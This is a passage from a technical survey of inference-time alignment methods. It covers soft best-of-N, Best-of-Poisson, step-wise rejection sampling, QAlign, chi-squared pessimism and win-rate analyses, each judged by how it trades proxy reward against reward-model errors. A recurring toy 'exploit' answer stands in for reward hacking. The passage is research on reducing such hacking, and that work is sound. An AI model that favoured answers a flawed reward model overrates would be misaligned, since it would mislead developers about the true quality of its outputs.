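The bound depends on the scores only through their range and rises to $R/\beta$ as $N$ grows. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ the limit is 10 nats, while the target in the three-answer example is only 1.63 nats from the base model. In *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) proved the tighter limit that, at every $N$, soft best-of-N is no further from the base model than its target is.

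They also give a way to estimate the divergence using only the candidates. The estimate is $\log N$ minus the entropy of the $N$ weights (a measure of how evenly they are spread) after scaling them to sum to one. Averaged over many batches, it is at least the sampler's divergence from the base model and at most $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats above the target's.

### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-N has two settings, $N$ and β. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proposed a rule with only one, a positive number μ:

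1. Draw a whole number $k$ from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and set $N=k+1$.
2. Run ordinary best-of-N with that many samples.

Averaging over $N$ gives the distribution of the returned answer. For a fixed $N$, the density of the answer's rank $u$ is $Nu^{N-1}$, as the previous section showed. Weighting each $N$ by its Poisson probability gives

$$q_\mu(u)=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}\,(k+1)u^k=(\mu u+1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}$$

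If the proxy rewards are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, an answer's rank equals its score $u$, and the KL-regularised target has a density proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$. The Best-of-Poisson density is also exponential, apart from the slowly varying factor $\mu u+1$. Khalaf and colleagues compared the two numerically, choosing $\beta$ so that both had the same average reward. Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base model was never more than 0.007 nats above the target's.

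Best-of-Poisson saves little divergence because ordinary best-of-N is already close to the minimum. With uniform scores, best-of-4 reaches an average reward of 0.80 at a divergence of 0.636 nats. Best-of-Poisson reaches the same reward at 0.618, and the minimum possible is 0.617. It also takes more computation, averaging 4.7 draws instead of four. Its practical advantage is that it is easy to tune, since μ can vary continuously, and Khalaf and colleagues provide a tuning procedure called HedgeTune.

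Best-of-Poisson stops matching the target when the scores are uneven because, like best-of-N, it uses only their order, while the target also depends on the gaps between them. In the three-answer example with an average of 14 draws, Best-of-Poisson returns the exploit 13% of the time and has a true reward of 0.622. Best-of-14 gives almost the same figures, and the target's true reward is below 0.622 for every choice of β.

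### The cost of exact sampling

Rejection sampling, described in the first section, samples exactly from the target but can need many draws. In the three-answer example, it takes 8.5 draws on average at β = 0.2 and 35 at β = 0.1.

These numbers are modest because one draw in a hundred gets the maximum score. Suppose instead that every answer to some prompt scores 0.5, but the developer knows only that scores cannot exceed 1. Each draw is then 0.5 below the assumed maximum and is accepted with probability $e^{-0.5/\beta}$, so the sampler needs 148 draws on average at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.05. In the worst case, the expected number of draws is $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the score range, so halving β squares it. Truncated rejection sampling limits the number of draws by stopping early, but its samples no longer follow the target exactly.

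Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, reduce the cost by accepting or rejecting at each step of generation instead of waiting for a finished answer. A step can be a new token, or one round of refinement in a diffusion model, which turns noise into an output gradually. The method estimates the *soft value* of each partial output $x$:

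$$v(x)=\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}\;\big|\;\text{the base model continues from }x\big]$$

If these values are exact, accepting each proposed step with probability proportional to $e^{v(x)}$ produces the target. The simplest version compares every value with the highest value possible anywhere. This still takes exponential time, because it rejects almost all continuations of a partial output that can no longer lead to a top score.

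Madhow and colleagues replace that global maximum with a learned baseline, which depends on the partial output so far:

1. Generate outputs from the base model and use their rewards to estimate the soft values.
2. Learn a baseline that the value of the next step exceeds with probability at most δ.
3. Propose a next step from the base model, and accept it with probability $\min\{1,e^{v-b}\}$, where $v$ is the estimated value and $b$ the baseline.
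4. Repeat until the sampler accepts a step, then move on to the next one.

The baseline can differ between partial outputs without causing bias, because all proposals at the same point share it and it cancels. Errors occur when $v$ is above $b$, because the sampler accepts all such proposals with probability one, although the target gives more weight to those with higher values. A smaller δ makes these cases rarer but raises the baseline, so the sampler needs more proposals.

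The error guarantee uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of outputs. If the estimated values at step $t$ vary no more widely than a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma_t$, the distance from exact sampling with the same estimated values is, up to a constant, at most

$$\delta\sum_t \exp\!\Big(2\sigma_t\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}+2\epsilon_0\Big)$$

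where $\epsilon_0$ accounts for learning the baseline from limited data. The sum depends on how much the values vary at each step, so it can be far smaller than a bound based on the full range of scores.

In a two-dimensional test problem, Madhow and colleagues' method matched the alignment strength of best-of-N with 7 times fewer queries to the base model, and that of exact rejection sampling with 12.5 times fewer. The savings were smaller on LLaDA, a language model that generates text by diffusion. There, with a fixed prompt, the method needed 20–40% fewer queries than best-of-N for comparable results. These counts leave out the one-off computation needed to learn the values and baselines, which the savings offset only if a developer generates many answers.

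The method also depends on accurate soft values. Madhow and colleagues' bound on this second source of error multiplies the estimation error by a factor exponential in the score range divided by β. The guarantee therefore still has an exponential term under strong optimisation, even though the sampler itself runs quickly.

Rohatgi and colleagues show how small errors accumulate over many steps. In their example, a base model writes strings of *a*, *b* and *c* at random, and the target is all strings without *c*. The value estimate is too high by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ whenever the latest letter is *a*. Step-by-step sampling therefore chooses *a* slightly too often at each step, and over $H$ letters the total variation distance from the target grows in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt H$ until it levels off. They propose a sampler that sometimes erases steps it has already accepted, so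 that it can use later evidence to correct earlier mistakes.

*Sample, Don't Search* avoids estimating values for partial answers. Its method, QAlign, starts with one complete answer and repeatedly regenerates everything after a randomly chosen position. It accepts the new version with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat r(y_{\text{new}})-\hat r(y_{\text{old}})}{\beta}\Big)\cdot\frac{|y_{\text{old}}|}{|y_{\text{new}}|}\right\}$$

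where $|y|$ is the length of an answer, and otherwise keeps the old one. The length ratio corrects for the fact that any given position is less likely to come up in a longer answer. Over many rounds the answers come to follow the target, and the method needs neither $Z$ nor a maximum score. Successive answers resemble each other, so convergence can be slow.

On mathematics problems, QAlign kept improving with more computation, while best-of-N eventually got worse. But QAlign chose its final answer by majority vote over its samples, so the comparison measures the effect of voting as well as the choice of target.

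### When the proxy reward is wrong

Even a perfect sampler returns exploits if the target gives them high probability. The table gives the exact target for the three-answer example at several values of β, with best-of-14 for comparison.

| Rule | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | KL from base model | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, β = 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.01 | 0.527 |
| Target, β = 0.2 | 0.632 | 0.283 | 0.085 | 0.28 | 0.542 |
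| Target, β = 0.1 | 0.215 | 0.431 | 0.354 | 1.63 | 0.452 |
| Target, β = 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.141 | 0.855 | 3.85 | 0.115 |
| Best-of-14 | 0.229 | 0.640 | 0.131 | 1.28 | 0.626 |

The target's true reward peaks near 0.542 around β = 0.2, barely above the base model's 0.522, and falls to 0.452 by β = 0.1. Best-of-N peaks much higher, at 0.626 with $N=14$.

The exponential weights cause the difference. The exploit scores 0.2 more than the good answer, so the target raises the exploit's probability relative to the good answer's by a factor of $e^{0.2/\beta}$. This factor is 2.7 at β = 0.2, 7.4 at β = 0.1 and 55 at β = 0.05. For best-of-14 it is only 1.8, because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores and not the size of the gap between them.

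The target has the highest proxy reward possible for its KL divergence from the base model, but here that is a disadvantage. At β ≈ 0.112, its divergence matches that of best-of-14. Its proxy reward is slightly higher (0.769 against 0.758), but it returns exploits 28% of the time, compared with 13% for best-of-14, and its true reward is only 0.486.

The ranking reverses if the exploit's lead is small, for example if the reward model scores it at 0.81 instead of 1.0. Best-of-N behaves as before, since the order of the scores is unchanged. The target can now favour good answers over ordinary ones without favouring exploits much more, and at β = 0.05 its true reward reaches 0.70. Which rule is better therefore depends on whether large score gaps reflect real differences in quality. Verdun and colleagues give an example in which a rare answer scores far above two others, as the exploit does here,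 but they assume the score is correct. Favouring the rare answer is then correct, and best-of-N has a worse trade-off than soft best-of-N until $N$ reaches about 50.

Aminian and colleagues analysed soft best-of-N when the proxy is wrong. They measure its error by

$$\varepsilon_\beta=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\exp\big((r^\star(y)-\hat r(y))^2/\beta\big)\Big]$$

For large β this is close to the average squared error on base-model answers, and as β approaches zero it rises to the largest squared error on any answer, $\varepsilon_0$. Let $C_{\hat r}$ and $C_{r^\star}$ be one divided by the base model's probability of giving a top answer, as judged by the proxy and by the true reward. With unlimited samples, they bound the regret against always returning a truly best answer by

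$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\beta}\,\Big(\sqrt{C_{\hat r}}+\sqrt{C_{r^\star}}\Big)+\beta\log C_{r^\star}$$

A finite $N$ adds a term that shrinks as $N$ grows. The bound for best-of-N has $\varepsilon_0$ in place of $\varepsilon_\beta$ and no last term. Smoothing therefore reduces the penalty for the worst errors, but adds a cost for choosing lower-scoring answers on purpose. It gives the smaller bound when

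$$\beta\log C_{r^\star}<\big(\sqrt{\varepsilon_0}-\sqrt{\varepsilon_\beta}\big)\Big(\sqrt{C_{\hat r}}+\sqrt{C_{r^\star}}\Big)$$

The condition printed in their paper leaves out the square roots on the errors. If the proxy is perfect, the right-hand side is zero and smoothing has only drawbacks.

A smaller upper bound doesn't prove a smaller regret, and these bounds can be very loose. In the three-answer example at β = 0.2, they are about 6.2 with smoothing and 13.3 without, although no rule can have a regret above 0.8. Exact calculation shows that smoothing helps in this example once $N$ is already too large. At $N=64$, soft best-of-N with β = 0.2 raises the true reward from best-of-N's 0.420 to about 0.54. At $N=14$, however, smoothing with β = 0.1 lowers it from 0.626 to about 0.59, because the sampler more often picks an ordinary answer over a good one.

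Aminian and colleagues found a similar pattern with OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, on prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. They used another language model's judgement as the true reward. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large $N$, and soft best-of-N reduced this decline.

Another option is to keep the target and repair the reward model. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the base model gives bad answers with a small total probability ε, and the proxy reward model scores them γ above the good ones. Samples from the target are mostly bad once β falls below $\gamma/\log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$. Expert labels on ordinary base-model answers rarely reveal the problem, because few of those answers are bad.

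They propose labelling the kinds of answers that optimisation is likely to produce. Their method starts from the distribution optimised for the current proxy, gives extra weight to its rarer answers, and sends a sample from the reweighted distribution to experts. In their simplified case, the number of labels this requires does not depend on ε, whereas labelling base-model answers fails even when the number of labels grows as $1/\varepsilon$. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the reward with these labels reduced reward hacking, while the same procedure with labels on base-model answers did not.

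## The view that best-of-N over-trusts the reward model and needs pessimism

Correcting a flawed reward model with expert labels takes time and money. A developer can instead keep the model and discount its high scores where little evidence supports them. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns only from a fixed record, call this *pessimism*. Huang and colleagues built a theory of selection on it and argue that best-of-N cannot apply the discount properly, because a larger N finds more good answers but also more of the reward model's errors. They propose a sampler with a separate setting for caution.

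### Regret, error and coverage

Regret is a shortfall in true reward against a comparison policy $\pi^\star$, which can be any distribution over answers that a developer might hope to match. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected true reward of $\pi$, the regret of a method that returns answers from $\hat\pi$ is

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)$$

In the three-answer example, a natural comparison policy always returns the good answer and scores 0.8. The regret relative to this policy is 0.278 for a single base-model draw and 0.174 for best-of-14.

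The theory measures the reward model as in the first section, by its mean squared error on base-model answers:

$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(y)-r^\star(y))^2\big]$$

It describes the comparison policy by its *average coverage coefficient*, the average density ratio of the answers that policy gives:

$$C(\pi^\star)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^\star}\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

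A small coefficient means good coverage. The base model has a coefficient of 1, a policy that always returns the good answer has 1/0.09 ≈ 11, and a policy that always returns the exploit has 100.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality connects the two numbers. For any distribution $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big|\hat r-r^\star\big|=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\big|\hat r-r^\star\big|\right]\le\sqrt{C(\pi)\,\varepsilon^2}$$

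A reward model that is accurate on ordinary draws therefore stays fairly accurate on any distribution with a small coefficient. In the example, $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.01, so the bound for a sampler that always returns the exploit is $\sqrt{100\times0.01}=1$, which is exactly the reward model's error on the exploit.

### A limit on every method

Huang and colleagues proved that no selection method can guarantee a regret much below $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. Take any method, and any $C$ between 16 and the largest coefficient possible for the base model. Then there is a proxy reward, a true reward within mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ of it, and a comparison policy with a coefficient of at most $C$, for which

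$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

More samples do not help, because the missing information is about the true reward, which the method never observes.

The proof gives every answer the same proxy reward, so the scores offer no guidance, but the method must still return answers with some distribution $\hat\pi$. An adversary then sets the true reward by adding to each score an amount proportional to $(\pi^\star(y)-\hat\pi(y))/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, scaled so that the mean squared error is $\varepsilon^2$. This favours whatever the method returns too rarely, and the regret comes to

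$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_y\frac{(\pi^\star(y)-\hat\pi(y))^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}}$$

The adversary also chooses the comparison policy after seeing $\hat\pi$. If the method has moved far from the base model, with a coefficient above $C/8$, the adversary compares it with the base model, and the sum becomes the method's own coefficient minus one. Otherwise, the adversary compares it with a policy that favours rare answers. The regret is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ whether the method moves far from the base model or stays close to it.

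### Where best-of-N falls short

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues proved an upper bound with two main terms. When scores lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and $N$ is at least about $C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$, the regret is, up to a constant factor, at most

$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

The $C/N$ term accounts for the error from having too few candidates. Its derivation uses a rejection sampler that approximates the comparison policy with the same $N$ candidates. The sampler cannot reproduce density ratios above some cap $M$, which must be smaller than $N$ by a logarithmic factor for the sampler to reliably accept one of the candidates. At most a fraction $C/M$ of the comparison policy's probability lies above the cap. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring candidate from the same batch, so its proxy reward is at least as high as the rejection sampler's.

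The other term, $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, accounts for the loss from trusting the scores. Best-of-N's density ratios never exceed $N$, so its coverage coefficient is at most $N$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its average scoring error is at most $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$.

As $N$ grows, one term falls and the other rises. Leaving out logarithms and taking $R_{\max}=1$, they are equal when $C/N=\varepsilon\sqrt N$, which gives

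$$N=\left(\frac{C}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2/3},\qquad \text{regret}\approx C^{1/3}\varepsilon^{2/3}$$

With $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the best $N$ is about 460 and best-of-N's bound is 0.022, whereas $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ is only 0.003. Halving best-of-N's bound requires reducing the reward model's $\varepsilon$ by a factor of 2.8.

A loose proof could also produce a gap like this, so Huang and colleagues constructed problems on which best-of-N really does this badly. Their base model gives answers of type 1, 2, 3 and so on with probabilities $3/4^i$. The comparison policy gives them with probabilities $1/2^i$ up to type $I$, and beyond that the density ratio between the two is constant. With $I=20$, the average coverage coefficient is below 8, but the largest density ratio is about a million. However large $N$ is, the comparison policy still gives some answers that are too rare to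 appear reliably among $N$ draws from the base model. Best-of-N misses these answers if they are the valuable ones, and it often returns answers with probability around $1/N$ if the reward model overrates them.

For every $N$ there is a problem of this kind on which the regret is of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The problem depends on $N$, so the theorem does not show that every choice of $N$ fails on the same problem.

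Best-of-N does much better when the comparison policy has no extreme density ratios. The *uniform coverage coefficient* $C_\infty$ is the largest density ratio of any answer, whereas $C$ is an average. In terms of $C_\infty$, the bound becomes

$$R_{\max}\,e^{-N/C_\infty}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

The regret from drawing too few candidates now falls exponentially with the number of draws. It becomes negligible after about $C_\infty\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$ draws, and the total regret is then of order $\sqrt{C_\infty\varepsilon^2}$ up to a logarithmic factor. If $C_\infty$ is close to $C$, this is nearly the best any method can guarantee.

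The two coefficients both equal $1/p$ when answers are either right or wrong and the comparison policy is the base model restricted to right answers, where $p$ is the fraction of base-model answers that are right. Huang and colleagues suspect that this equality is why a well-tuned best-of-N often matched their sampler on tests with right-or-wrong answers. The comparison also depends on measuring regret in expected reward. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds best-of-N optimal up to a logarithmic factor when regret is measured as a shortfall in win rate.

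### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely to guard against a reward model's errors when those errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

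They start with a base model whose proxy rewards have a heavy tail. They raise the probability of a score above $t$ to $c/t$ for some constant $c$, and scale down everything else. Each answer in the raised group scores more than $t$, so the average proxy reward rises by at least about $c$. The KL divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(\hat r>t)}$$

With a heavy tail, this logarithm eventually grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so the divergence goes to zero as $t$ increases. Since $c$ was arbitrary, the average proxy reward can be as high as we like with almost no divergence.

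Suppose a base-model answer scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. Raising the probability of a score above one million from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-5}$ adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward, with a KL divergence from the base model of only 0.0003 nats. If the base-model probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, raising the probability of such a score to $10^{-5}$ would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

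The true reward hardly benefits. If its tails are no heavier than a bell curve's, Mroueh's theorem limits its gain at a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats to about 0.02 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues conclude that a policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and no more true reward than the base model. The KL-regularised target does not exist in this case, because its normalising constant $Z$ is infinite for every β.

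A different penalty doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kwa and colleagues also study a rule that keeps only answers scoring above a threshold. If the errors are independent of true quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average true quality of the kept answers eventually returns to that of unfiltered answers, because the highest scores come almost entirely from large errors.

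Kwa and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result for light-tailed errors. If these errors are independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises average true quality without limit. This can fail when the errors aren't independent. In their example, true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes random errors (with variance 4) only on answers whose quality lies between −1 and 1. Strong selection then mostly picks mediocre answers whose scores were raised by error. They say that average true quality tends to 0 as selection gets stronger. I calculate a limit of 1 from their set-up, but in either case true quality doesn't grow without limit.

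They found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, based on language models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores but found none that could be exploited with little KL divergence. Returning the best sequence 1% of the time would have required a divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Rewards on a bounded scale, as in the three-answer example, cannot have heavy tails.

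KL regularisation can be too weak even when rewards are bounded. With scores between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the KL-regularised target can make an answer up to $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ times as likely as under the base model. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Half of the base model's answers are a safe kind worth 0.5. Two rare kinds each have probability $1/2n$, where $n$ is the number of human comparisons used for training. One rare kind is worth 1, and the other is worth 0, as are all the remaining answers. With substantial probability the training data contain neither rare kind, so the reward model may score the worthless one at 1 and the excellent one at 0.

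A sensible aim here is to match the safe answer, whose coverage coefficient is only 2. With $n=100$, the KL-regularised target has a regret of at least 0.08 against it at every β, because a small β gives too much probability to the overrated answer and a large β leaves too much on the worthless ordinary ones. The penalty described next reduces the regret to 0.01. Huang, Zhan and colleagues also give a more elaborate construction in which the KL-regularised target has large regret at every β.

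### A penalty that matches the error bound

The *χ² divergence* (chi-squared) penalises large density ratios much more heavily than KL does, because it averages their squares instead of their logarithms:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-1\right)^2\right]=\frac{C(\pi)-1}{2}$$

In the heavy-tailed example, the 0.0003-nat change has a coverage coefficient of about 100 million. But the χ² penalty also fails if the probability of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than $1/t^2$, because $\varepsilon^2$ is then infinite and the same trick works against it.

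When $\varepsilon^2$ is finite, the penalty has a direct justification. The average of two positive numbers is at least the square root of their product, so $\sqrt{C(\pi)\varepsilon^2}\le\tfrac{\beta}{2}C(\pi)+\tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}$. Combined with the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, this gives for every distribution

$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\frac{\beta}{2}C(\pi)-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}$$

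The last term is the same for every $\pi$, so maximising the proxy reward minus β times the χ² divergence maximises a lower bound on the true reward, which makes the rule pessimistic.

The regret bound follows quickly. The comparison policy's true reward exceeds its proxy reward by at most $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, where $C$ is its coefficient. The maximiser $\pi^\chi_\beta$ does at least as well as the comparison policy on the penalised objective. Putting these facts together gives

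$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\pi^\chi_\beta)\ \le\ \sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\beta}{2}C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}$$

The penalty cancels the term containing the maximiser's own coefficient. Best-of-N has no penalty, so its bound keeps the $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$ term. At $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt C$, the right-hand side of the penalised bound is $2\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which is eight times the lower bound for all methods.

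To find the maximiser, write $w(y)$ for its density ratio. The problem is to maximise

$$\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\Big[w(y)\,\hat r(y)-\frac{\beta}{2}\big(w(y)-1\big)^2\Big]$$

with no negative $w$ and $\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)w(y)=1$. With a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ for the second constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives $\hat r(y)-\beta(w(y)-1)-\mu=0$. Solving for $w$, and writing $\lambda$ for $\mu-\beta$, gives

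$$w(y)=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

The sampler never returns answers that score at or below λ. Above λ, an answer's density ratio rises linearly with its score, whereas under KL it rises exponentially. The density ratio is at most $1+R_{\max}/\beta$, which is 11 when $R_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, compared with about 22,000 under KL.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues first used this penalty to retrain models on human comparisons. Their method adds a small KL term to make the training objective work, and otherwise differs from a common training method by a single line.

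### Inference-Time Pessimism

Huang and colleagues call their sampler Inference-Time Pessimism. The developer chooses β and a budget $N$, and the sampler then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw $N$ answers from the base model and score them.
2. Find the $\hat\lambda$ for which the weights $\max\{0,(\hat r(y)-\hat\lambda)/\beta\}$ average exactly one over the batch.
3. Draw new answers one at a time, and accept each with probability $\max\{0,(\hat r(y)-\hat\lambda)/(R_{\max}-\hat\lambda)\}$.
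4. Return the first accepted answer. If the sampler rejects $N$ in a row, return one more base-model draw.

The second step is easy because the average weight falls as λ rises, in straight segments whose slope changes only at the observed scores, so software can sort the scores and check one segment at a time. The third step is the rejection sampling from the first section, with $M=(R_{\max}-\hat\lambda)/\beta$, and β cancels when the weight is divided by $M$.

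With a budget of order $R_{\max}/\beta$, times a logarithmic factor, the sampler's regret is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}+\beta C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

This bound matches the one for the exact χ² policy except for larger constants, so estimating λ and stopping after $N$ rejections do not change the rate. With the best β, the regret is of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ and the budget is of order $R_{\max}\sqrt C/\varepsilon$. For $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the budget is roughly 3,200 draws before constants and logarithms, about seven times best-of-N's 460. Much of this budget is unavoidable. Huang and colleagues show that any method using fewer than about $1/\varepsilon$ draws has a regret of order $1/N$ on some problem, again ignoring logarithms.

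Huang and colleagues call the sampler "scaling-monotonic", but the term applies only to its guarantee. For a fixed β, the bound holds at every sufficiently large $N$ and does not get worse as $N$ grows, because the sampler settles on a fixed distribution. The true reward can still fall as $N$ increases. In the three-answer example with β = 0.005 and λ known exactly, it falls from 0.52 with a budget of one draw to 0.43 with an unlimited budget. The one-draw budget does better because the sampler then usually accepts nothing and returns an ordinary draw.

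### The three-answer example with pessimism

The table gives the exact χ² policy for several values of β.

| β | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Largest density ratio | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.756 | 0.211 | 0.033 | 3.3 | 0.546 |
| 0.1 | 0.612 | 0.331 | 0.057 | 5.7 | 0.571 |
| 0.05 | 0.324 | 0.572 | 0.104 | 10.4 | 0.620 |
| 0.032 | 0 | 0.844 | 0.156 | 15.6 | 0.675 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.720 | 0.280 | 28 | 0.576 |
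| 0.005 | 0 | 0.540 | 0.460 | 46 | 0.432 |

The true reward peaks at 0.675 when β = 0.032. There λ reaches 0.5, the score of an ordinary answer, so the sampler stops returning ordinary answers. It still returns some at larger β, but once they are gone, lowering β further only moves probability from good answers to exploits. At β = 0.005 the policy is worse than a single draw from the base model, so pessimism also fails if the developer sets β too low for the size of the reward model's errors.

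At the peak, the sampler accepts every exploit, accepts good answers 60% of the time, and rejects all ordinary ones. It needs 15.6 draws on average to accept an answer, on top of those used to estimate λ. The estimate does not have to be perfect. If the first batch of 100 contained 92 ordinary answers, eight good ones and no exploits, $\hat\lambda$ would be 0.492 and the true reward would still be about 0.64.

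The pessimistic sampler has a higher true reward than best-of-14, the best choice of $N$ here, even though it returns exploits slightly more often (16% against 13%). This is because 23% of best-of-14's answers are ordinary, and the pessimistic sampler returns good ones in their place. The difference is larger at equal divergence. The χ² policy at its peak is 2.3 nats from the base model. At that divergence, best-of-N (with $N=36$) has a true reward of 0.55, and the KL-regularised target has 0.37.

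The formula $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt C$ gives β = 0.03 here when the comparison policy always returns the good answer. The true reward at that setting is 0.672, almost the maximum. But the formula requires the reward model's error and the coverage of good answers, and a developer usually knows neither.

### What caution costs

Now suppose the answer we called an exploit is excellent, with a true reward of 1.0. It might be a correct proof by an unusual method. The scores and base probabilities are unchanged, so every rule behaves as before.

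| Rule | True reward if the top answer is worthless | True reward if it is excellent |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.522 | 0.532 |
| χ² policy, β = 0.032 | 0.675 | 0.831 |
| Best-of-14 | 0.626 | 0.758 |
| Best-of-64 | 0.420 | 0.895 |
| KL-regularised target, β = 0.05 | 0.115 | 0.970 |

The cautious χ² policy stays at 0.831 however many answers it draws, because β fixes how often it returns the excellent one. Best-of-N overtakes it at 28 samples and approaches 1.0 as $N$ grows. The χ² policy would need β = 0.002 or less to return the excellent answer every time, and at that setting its true reward is zero if the top answer is worthless.

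No rule that uses only the scores can avoid this conflict. A sampler that returns the top-scoring answer with probability $p$ falls at least $0.8p$ short of the best possible reward if that answer is worthless, and at least $0.2(1-p)$ short if it is excellent. The larger of these two bounds is smallest at $p=0.2$, where both are 0.16. The χ² policy at β = 0.032 has shortfalls of 0.125 and 0.169 in the two cases, so its larger shortfall is close to the minimum of 0.16. Best-of-14 has shortfalls of 0.174 and 0.242.

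*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves in a simplified Gaussian model that pessimism strictly improves on best-of-N when set correctly. But developers don't always need protection against the worst case. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their sampler may be overly conservative where the reward model already scores answers too low, and that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's inaccuracy. In this example, if more than 80% of answers with the top score are excellent, the developer does better on average by returning one whenever it appears.

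## The view that best-of-N is optimal when judged by win rate

The case for χ² pessimism uses expected true reward to measure success and squared error to measure a reward model's mistakes. Ved Sriraman and Adam Block dispute both choices in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Conference on Learning Theory, 2026). They judge selection rules by win rate and a reward model by how often it picks the wrong answer from a pair. They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal by these measures, up to a logarithmic factor.

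As part of their motivation, Sriraman and Block point out that well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the χ² sampler in experiments, either by returning better answers or by needing fewer samples. The earlier theory explained this only for answers that are simply right or wrong.

### Measuring success and error by comparisons

Reward models learn from choices between answers, and nobody observes the true reward of an essay as a number. Sriraman and Block therefore doubt that a numerical true reward means anything beyond how it ranks the answers, and a win rate depends only on that ranking.

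Squared error also depends on the scale of the scores. If we double every proxy reward in the three-answer example, best-of-N returns exactly the same answers, but the mean squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.32. Sriraman and Block want a measure that stays the same whenever the ranking does. For a reward $r$, let $\phi_r(y,y')$ be 1 if $y$ scores higher than $y'$, ½ if they tie and 0 if $y$ scores lower. The *pairwise error* is the average disagreement between the proxy and true rewards on two base-model answers:

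$$\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big|\phi_{\hat r}(y,y')-\phi_{r^\star}(y,y')\big|$$

In the three-answer example, the two rewards rank a pair of answers differently only when exactly one of the pair is an exploit. The pairwise error is therefore 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198, regardless of the scale of the scores.

Sriraman and Block say that rescaling the scores leaves every selection rule unchanged, but at a fixed β it changes both the KL-regularised target and the χ² policy. Comparisons can also reveal more than the order of the answers, because under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model the share of people who prefer an answer shows how far ahead it is. But when one answer is far better, nearly everyone prefers it, so the size of the lead is hard to estimate from the votes. Sriraman and Block note that the number of comparisons needed to learn the scores grows exponentially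 with the largest reward.

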